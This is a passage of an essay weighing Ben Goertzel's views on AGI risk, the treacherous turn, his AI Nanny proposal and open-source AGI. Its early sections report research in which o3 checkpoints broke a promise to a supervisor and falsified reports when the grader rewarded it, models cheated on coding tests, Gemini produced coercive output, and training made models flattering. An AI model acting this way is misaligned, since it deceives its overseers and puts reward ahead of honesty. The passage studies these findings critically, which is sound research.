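Some of these questions can be studied by experiment, and Goertzel suggested one such experiment. Bostrom had warned of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely, and thought researchers could look for it in systems less intelligent than people. He wanted to know what conditions would produce it, and whether the relationship between an AI and its creators would affect how likely it was.

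Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* illustrates the logic with a chess program whose only goal is to maximize its reward number. While the program is weak, its best strategy is to play good chess, but if it became powerful enough, it would do better to remove the humans who might interfere and then set the number itself. Until then, it would be hard to detect by testing because it would look just like a program that is good at chess.

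The most literal attempt at Goertzel's experiment came from TrojAI, a research programme on hidden malicious behaviour in AI. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the evaluation team trained agents in simple simulated environments that contained an observer and rewarded a treacherous turn. No agent learned to make one naturally, but the team could easily produce the behaviour by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. This favours Goertzel a little, though agents in such simple environments may not have been able to work out that waiting would bring more reward.

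Language models are much more capable. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), current systems already show deception, awareness of their own circumstances and strategic planning, the abilities that a treacherous turn would need. A model with these abilities may not use them in this way, so it matters why a model behaves well when it does.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to examine which of the two a model has learned.

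To separate them, the researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the simplest version, one copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones, while the other learned the reverse. A model that cares about users should follow the users' preference in both cases. They put the preferences into training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test, as some models did.

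They applied the method to four saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

The researchers then tested a more serious choice than one about punctuation. They had a model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

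| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, but stayed dishonest after seeing documents in which only OpenAI's leadership cared about it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where a model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

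These results may not generalise far, because Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but struggled with the model trained to please users. It did better on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

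This shows one ingredient of a treacherous turn, good behaviour that depends on what a model predicts its overseer will reward. None of it is a treacherous turn itself, since no model waited for an opportunity or tried to seize power.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) also offers some evidence on Goertzel's question about relationships. It reports how often models produced coercive output under a neutral, a trusting or a distrustful framing, with 200 trials of each. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trusting framing cut the rate from 41.5 to 19 per cent, but the distrustful one did not raise it, contrary to the prediction. The other models tested were so rarely coercive that the framing could make little difference. The relationship may matter for some models, but the choice of model seems to matter more.

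Goertzel is right that trained minds are not random, but training can also produce traits that nobody chose. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain how in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. If high-scoring answers also happen to be more flattering than the rest, training that makes them more common will make the model more flattering, even if the grader did not score flattery. The researchers found that this follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes the average level of a trait according to how closely the trait varies with reproductive success, with reward in place of reproductive success. Their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in real language models.

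Goertzel could fairly answer that these are problems with training by reward, the approach he criticised in 2015. The o3 results support that criticism, but they also make it less reassuring, because developers went on to build their leading systems this way. Those systems had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and this did not stop the late version of o3 from putting the grader ahead of its promise. But none of these experiments tested an AI that people had raised as Goertzel proposed, which is different from one that has learned about people by reading.

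## What did Goertzel propose instead of slowing AI down?

Goertzel wanted researchers to build AGI in the open, and fairly soon, partly because he thought humanity would need its help. Raising an AGI among people was one part of this plan. Lazarus reported Goertzel's reasons in *Hong Kong artificial intelligence pioneer on immortality, the age of robots*, published in the *South China Morning Post* in 2015.

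Goertzel had a research team in Addis Ababa, and when he visited, it seemed to him that half the people lived on the street, hungry and ill. He hoped AI would make material wealth so cheap that everyone could get by, even under an economic system he called perverted. He also wanted people to live much longer. He and his colleagues were already comparing the DNA of people who had reached 110 with that of people who had lived to 80, but he thought the best way to cure ageing was to build a superhuman machine and let it do the hard science.

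He acknowledged that this was risky, calling the worst outcomes "extremely dark", and he worried that machines might take his children apart to use their molecules for hard-drive space. But he expected AI to arrive whether or not he took part, and he would rather it came from people who wanted to benefit the planet than from a secret military project. That is a good reason to take part only if doing so makes a good outcome more likely. Another team can also make AI arrive sooner or give careless people work to copy.

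### The proactionary principle

Goertzel took his general rule about new technology, the proactionary principle, from Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. More contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which people have a duty to protect the public once scientists find a plausible risk of harm, and may relax the protection only when later findings support a safer explanation. More's principle starts from the freedom to innovate. Under More's principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should judge its risks by the available science rather than popular perception, consider the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

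Goertzel liked to illustrate this with a caveman who warns his friends that farming could kill everybody. The caveman would be right that it could, but humanity did not get beyond apehood by being precautionary. Farming is a poor comparison with AGI, though, because it spread slowly, and a disaster in one valley left people in other valleys to learn from it.

The principle also helps Goertzel less than he suggested. It requires people to weigh the size of a possible harm, which is Bostrom's reason for caution, and people cannot estimate the odds of that harm from the available science. In practice, the principle mainly puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

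### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel's view of what an AGI would be like drew on the work of Weinbaum and Veitas, two researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they objected to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a definition Goertzel had long used. That definition assumes an agent already exists, separate from its surroundings and with its own goals. Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to explain how a system comes to have boundaries, problems and goals.

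Their answer was that intelligence is a process in which many separate agents, such as neurons or people, gradually learn to coordinate. If people who speak different languages meet at random, they soon talk mostly to those they can understand, and groups form without anyone planning them. Weinbaum and Veitas summarised the idea in a formula:

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

Here P is a population of agents, I measures how well their behaviour fits together, and OC measures how many different states the population can be in. If the agents all act independently, OC is high but their behaviour doesn't fit together, while if they all do the same thing, their behaviour fits together perfectly but the population can do very little. Intelligence needs a balance between I and OC, and that balance changes over time. They offered this as a conceptual formula, not as a working test for machines.

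They thought values arise much as prices do in a large market. Sellers may begin by asking very different prices for the same goods, but the prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information, without anyone fixing the right price beforehand.

Goertzel therefore thought people should stop trying to guarantee that an AGI will keep its first goals forever. Instead, they should treat those goals as scaffolding, build the AGI to be cooperative, and take part in its development as they would in a child's. As children grow, their interests change as well as their abilities. He expected a cooperative AGI to be open to feedback, and so less likely to arrive at a grotesque interpretation of its instructions.

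People who were more worried than Goertzel also saw promise in teaching. Yampolskiy (2015) co-wrote a survey of responses to AGI risk that named value learning and human-like designs as the most promising long-term approaches. Its list of promising medium-term approaches, however, began with regulation.

Open-ended development is risky to rely on because it can end badly. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves gave the example of a cell that mutates into a cancer cell as stable as a healthy one. Their theory describes how values form but gives no reason to expect that those values will suit us.

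In 2026 Goertzel told the podcaster Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had found a fairly rigorous mathematical argument that an already compassionate AGI would probably stay compassionate while rewriting itself, if it had the right design and enough intelligence. He could not prove the same for a system barely at human level, and he had not convinced himself that a nasty AGI would become kind. In 2015 he had thought that preserving an AGI's goals was the wrong problem to work on, but by 2026 he had spent a good deal of time on it, as Yudkowsky had before him.

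### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel once proposed having an AGI slow technology down. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) observed that small groups can do increasing damage with less money and skill. He thought that nobody could halt technology, that human institutions could not monitor it, and that a reliably friendly superintelligence was far beyond current science. He suggested that a more limited AGI might protect people from themselves while they worked out how to build a better one.

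He imagined a Nanny about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened this work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it, from changing its own goals, and from rapidly making itself much more intelligent. Within 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary, it would hand over to a more intelligent AI. In a journal article the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

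Goertzel and Bostrom both valued extra time, but Bostrom wanted it before anyone built a powerful AGI, and Goertzel wanted to gain it by building one. Goertzel's Nanny would therefore have to be safe from the start. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

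Goertzel's partial answer was that the Nanny would not improve itself beyond recognition. He thought the really thorny problem was keeping an AI's goals intact through that kind of change, and that building a Nanny was "merely" very difficult engineering by comparison. Someone would still have to specify its goals correctly, and he admitted that this had no perfect solution. He would instruct the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but he recognised that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He also imagined a critic asking what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw after switching it on, when they could no longer undo the mistake, and he replied only "Oops."

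### How much risk would be worth taking?

Goertzel's best argument for building AGI is the idea behind the Nanny, that AGI could save people from other dangers. In 2015 he called the odds of AGI saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons "pretty high".

Here is an invented example of such an argument, not Goertzel's own. Suppose other technologies carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and AGI would halve that risk. The chance of survival is 0.90 without AGI and (1 − r) × 0.95 with it, where r is the extinction risk from AGI itself. Building AGI therefore improves the odds only if r is below 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent.

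The answer depends heavily on the risk from other technologies. If that risk is 40 per cent and AGI halves it, the highest acceptable risk from AGI rises to 25 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Someone pessimistic enough about nuclear war and engineered diseases can therefore reasonably accept a rather dangerous AGI. Goertzel was pessimistic about both, but when Shapira asked him for the probability of doom, he jokingly answered π per cent and called trying to pinpoint such odds a fool's game. Without those odds, his argument shows only that AGI might be worth the risk.

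The example also assumes that people must build AGI now or never, when they could build it later. Suppose they wait, run a 1 per cent risk of extinction from other technologies in the meantime, and use the time to reduce the risk from AGI itself from 5 to 2 per cent. Suppose too that other technologies still carry a 5 per cent risk once AGI arrives.

| Choice in the invented example | Calculation | Chance of survival |
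|---|---|---:|
| Never build AGI | 0.90 | 90.0% |
| Build it now | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.3% |
| Wait, then build it | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 | 92.2% |

Waiting is better than building now, which is slightly better than never building. With different numbers, building now would be better than waiting, for instance if waiting did little to make AGI safer.

Goertzel replied that nobody could force the whole world to delay AI. If the United States stopped work on it, he wrote in 2011, China and Russia would probably treat this as an opportunity rather than an example to follow. He thought AGI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need special materials and have few commercial uses. These are serious obstacles to a delay, but they don't show that it would be undesirable.

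In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom himself argued against long delays in many circumstances, considering only the interests of people already alive. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

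That is much higher than the 5.3 per cent above because Bostrom was counting years of life for existing people, not humanity's chance of survival. He also treated the choice as one of timing. Unless the initial risk was very high and safety research slow, in his model it was usually best to wait no more than a few years, and often not to wait at all. For many of the cases he modelled, he favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He had moved a long way towards Goertzel, at least on the harm done by waiting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, and wrote that the paper had shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

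### Open source or a small elite?

Goertzel also objected to restricting AGI because of who would be left in charge. He used "Friendly AI vanguardism" for the belief that safe superintelligence is so difficult that only a few exceptionally rational people should work on it. He found this belief in the Singularity Institute's early plans and, in a subtler form, in Bostrom's book. Bostrom had written that an international project might need to physically isolate its scientists and let them communicate with the world through a single vetted channel. He also wrote that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project that employed just one scientist.

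Goertzel treated the second remark as a proposal. In context, it looks more like a logical point that many people can have a say in a project's aims without working on it. But having scientists work in isolation was a real suggestion, and it alarmed Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted. Tsegaye called it "the highway to tyranny" because he thought whoever had guns and money would control the few who controlled AGI.

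OpenCog, by contrast, was open source. Goertzel argued that open-source development would draw on the technical and moral insight of the whole world and make it more likely that several AGIs would emerge in different places and have to coordinate. He guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project could. He conceded that people with bad aims could copy the code in private and use it to build killer robots or an "evil superintelligence". He and a colleague, Joel Pitt, had written an essay in 2012 on how to make open-source AGI friendlier, but people could still change code that was designed to be friendly.

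Musk came to a similar view about openness. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that planned to make its work freely available, and Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Alexander (2015) criticised the plan almost immediately in *Should AI Be Open?*. He was responding to OpenAI, but most of what he wrote also applies to Goertzel's proposal.

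Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing because he just wants to finish first. This gives Dr. Amoral an advantage, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her team and keep her ahead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI develops.

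This argument assumes that AI will leap from modest to superhuman ability very quickly, and that it will be hard to control without careful preparation. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable. Even then he doubted it was needed, because a government could break up any company that became too powerful. This is the weakest part of his case, since Tsegaye feared that powerful people would control the AI and use it against everyone else.

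Goertzel never accepted that AGI would be so hard to control, but he moved closer to Alexander's assumption about speed. In 2010 he was unconvinced by the idea of a very sudden takeoff. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, and perhaps sooner. A faster increase would give other people's AGIs less time to restrain a dangerous one.

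### Does a Nanny fit with open development?

Goertzel opposed central control, so it was odd for him to suggest the Nanny, a machine that would watch everyone and decide which technologies to allow. He wrote that part of him rebelled against the idea, and he called it odious, like government, but perhaps necessary. In 2015 he described the Nanny as a kind of police state, though a compassionate one that would abolish scarcity.

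A critic might suspect the AI Nanny's developers of adding a secret override so that it obeyed only them. Goertzel replied that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely, and that anyone suspected of having the password might be captured and tortured for it. He later suggested that a Nanny could emerge partly by itself from "sousveillance", in which ordinary people use cameras and AI to watch one another and the authorities.

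That is consistent while people are building the Nanny, but once it was running, it would have to stop anyone who had copied the open code from building a rival. Goertzel also argued that the Nanny would not become power-hungry because it would have no rivals, whereas his case for open source relied on many AGIs balancing one another. These two arrangements could exist at different times, but not together.

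The Nanny would also need to keep its goals stable for up to two centuries, although Goertzel expected the goals of advanced minds to drift. He could say that the Nanny would be too limited to outgrow its goals, but it would still be much more intelligent than the people responsible for noticing if its goals changed.

### From the 2023 pause letter to 2026

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work on language models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) quoted More's principle and called the letter's reasons "weak tea" for an emergency. He was willing to ban a model that demonstrably turned its users into murderers, but not one that might someday contribute to something dangerous. Instead of a pause, he wanted open and decentralised AGI projects to overtake the big technology companies.

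His case against the pause relied partly on his prediction that language models could never become AGI, and that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would almost certainly remain unable to make large creative leaps beyond their training data. He also listed long chains of careful, original reasoning among their weaknesses. His forecast has failed, since AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Goertzel himself told Shapira that language models could do mathematics and work out new physics theories, although he still called them derivative and noted that companies combine them with other software, such as proof checkers. A pause in 2023 would have affected much more powerful technology than he expected.

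Goertzel published *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto* in November 2023. In its subtitle, he wrote that he was working to create beneficial AGI "sooner rather than later" and that readers probably should too. In 2010 he had doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, and in the title of a May 2024 post, he called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept".

His next major reply was to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel repeated his old complaint that they went from saying catastrophe was possible to saying it was nearly certain. This time he also warned that "fear-mongering" could drive AGI development underground or give control to a small elite. A reader pointed out in the comments, though, that the book's claim was about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques,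 and Goertzel wanted to use different ones.

Goertzel argued that decentralised AGI would be technically safer, because a system shaped by thousands or millions of people would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals. He compared this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. The comparison works for accidental bugs, which many volunteers can find and fix, but it is less reassuring about the risk of someone deliberately running a harmful version.

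Goertzel had also become more worried about the period before AGI could make everyone rich. He feared that automation would destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared, that countries too poor to pay a basic income would suffer most, and that this could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. Ethiopia, the country he had hoped AI would help, has little money for a basic income.

When Shapira asked whether he would speed up all AI research if he could, Goertzel said yes, because he thought his own group would then still reach AGI first. He described himself as "more d/acc than e/acc", meaning that he favoured decentralised acceleration over acceleration in general. He thought the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence was the most dangerous. He would rather have many groups around the world trying to control early AGIs than have Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each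 in charge of one.

Someone can want both delay and decentralisation. For example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would be hard to carry out.

### Who is ahead in late 2026?

The decentralised projects have not overtaken the companies. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving AI forward, and hoped OpenCog would help shift the centre of AGI development towards volunteers, universities and start-ups. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Many people can use powerful AI through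 these models, but a few companies still decide how to train it.

Goertzel's own system is now called Hyperon. According to a February 2024 news report shared by BillK (2024) in *‘Baby AGI’ could be a reality in early 2025*, Goertzel expected an early prototype framework for AGI as soon as the following year. In 2026 he told Shapira that the infrastructure basically worked and that his team was moving decades of earlier prototypes onto it. He didn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, but hoped to compete by building a community of volunteers like the one behind the Linux operating system and by using spare computing power on people's phones and laptops.

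His team had also begun experimenting with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a long-term memory and can rewrite its own code. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted. It also occasionally disabled itself, so the team started having it test changes on a copy first. Goertzel knew it was far from AGI. When he spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet added the goals of compassion and helpfulness that he was counting on to make an AGI safe.
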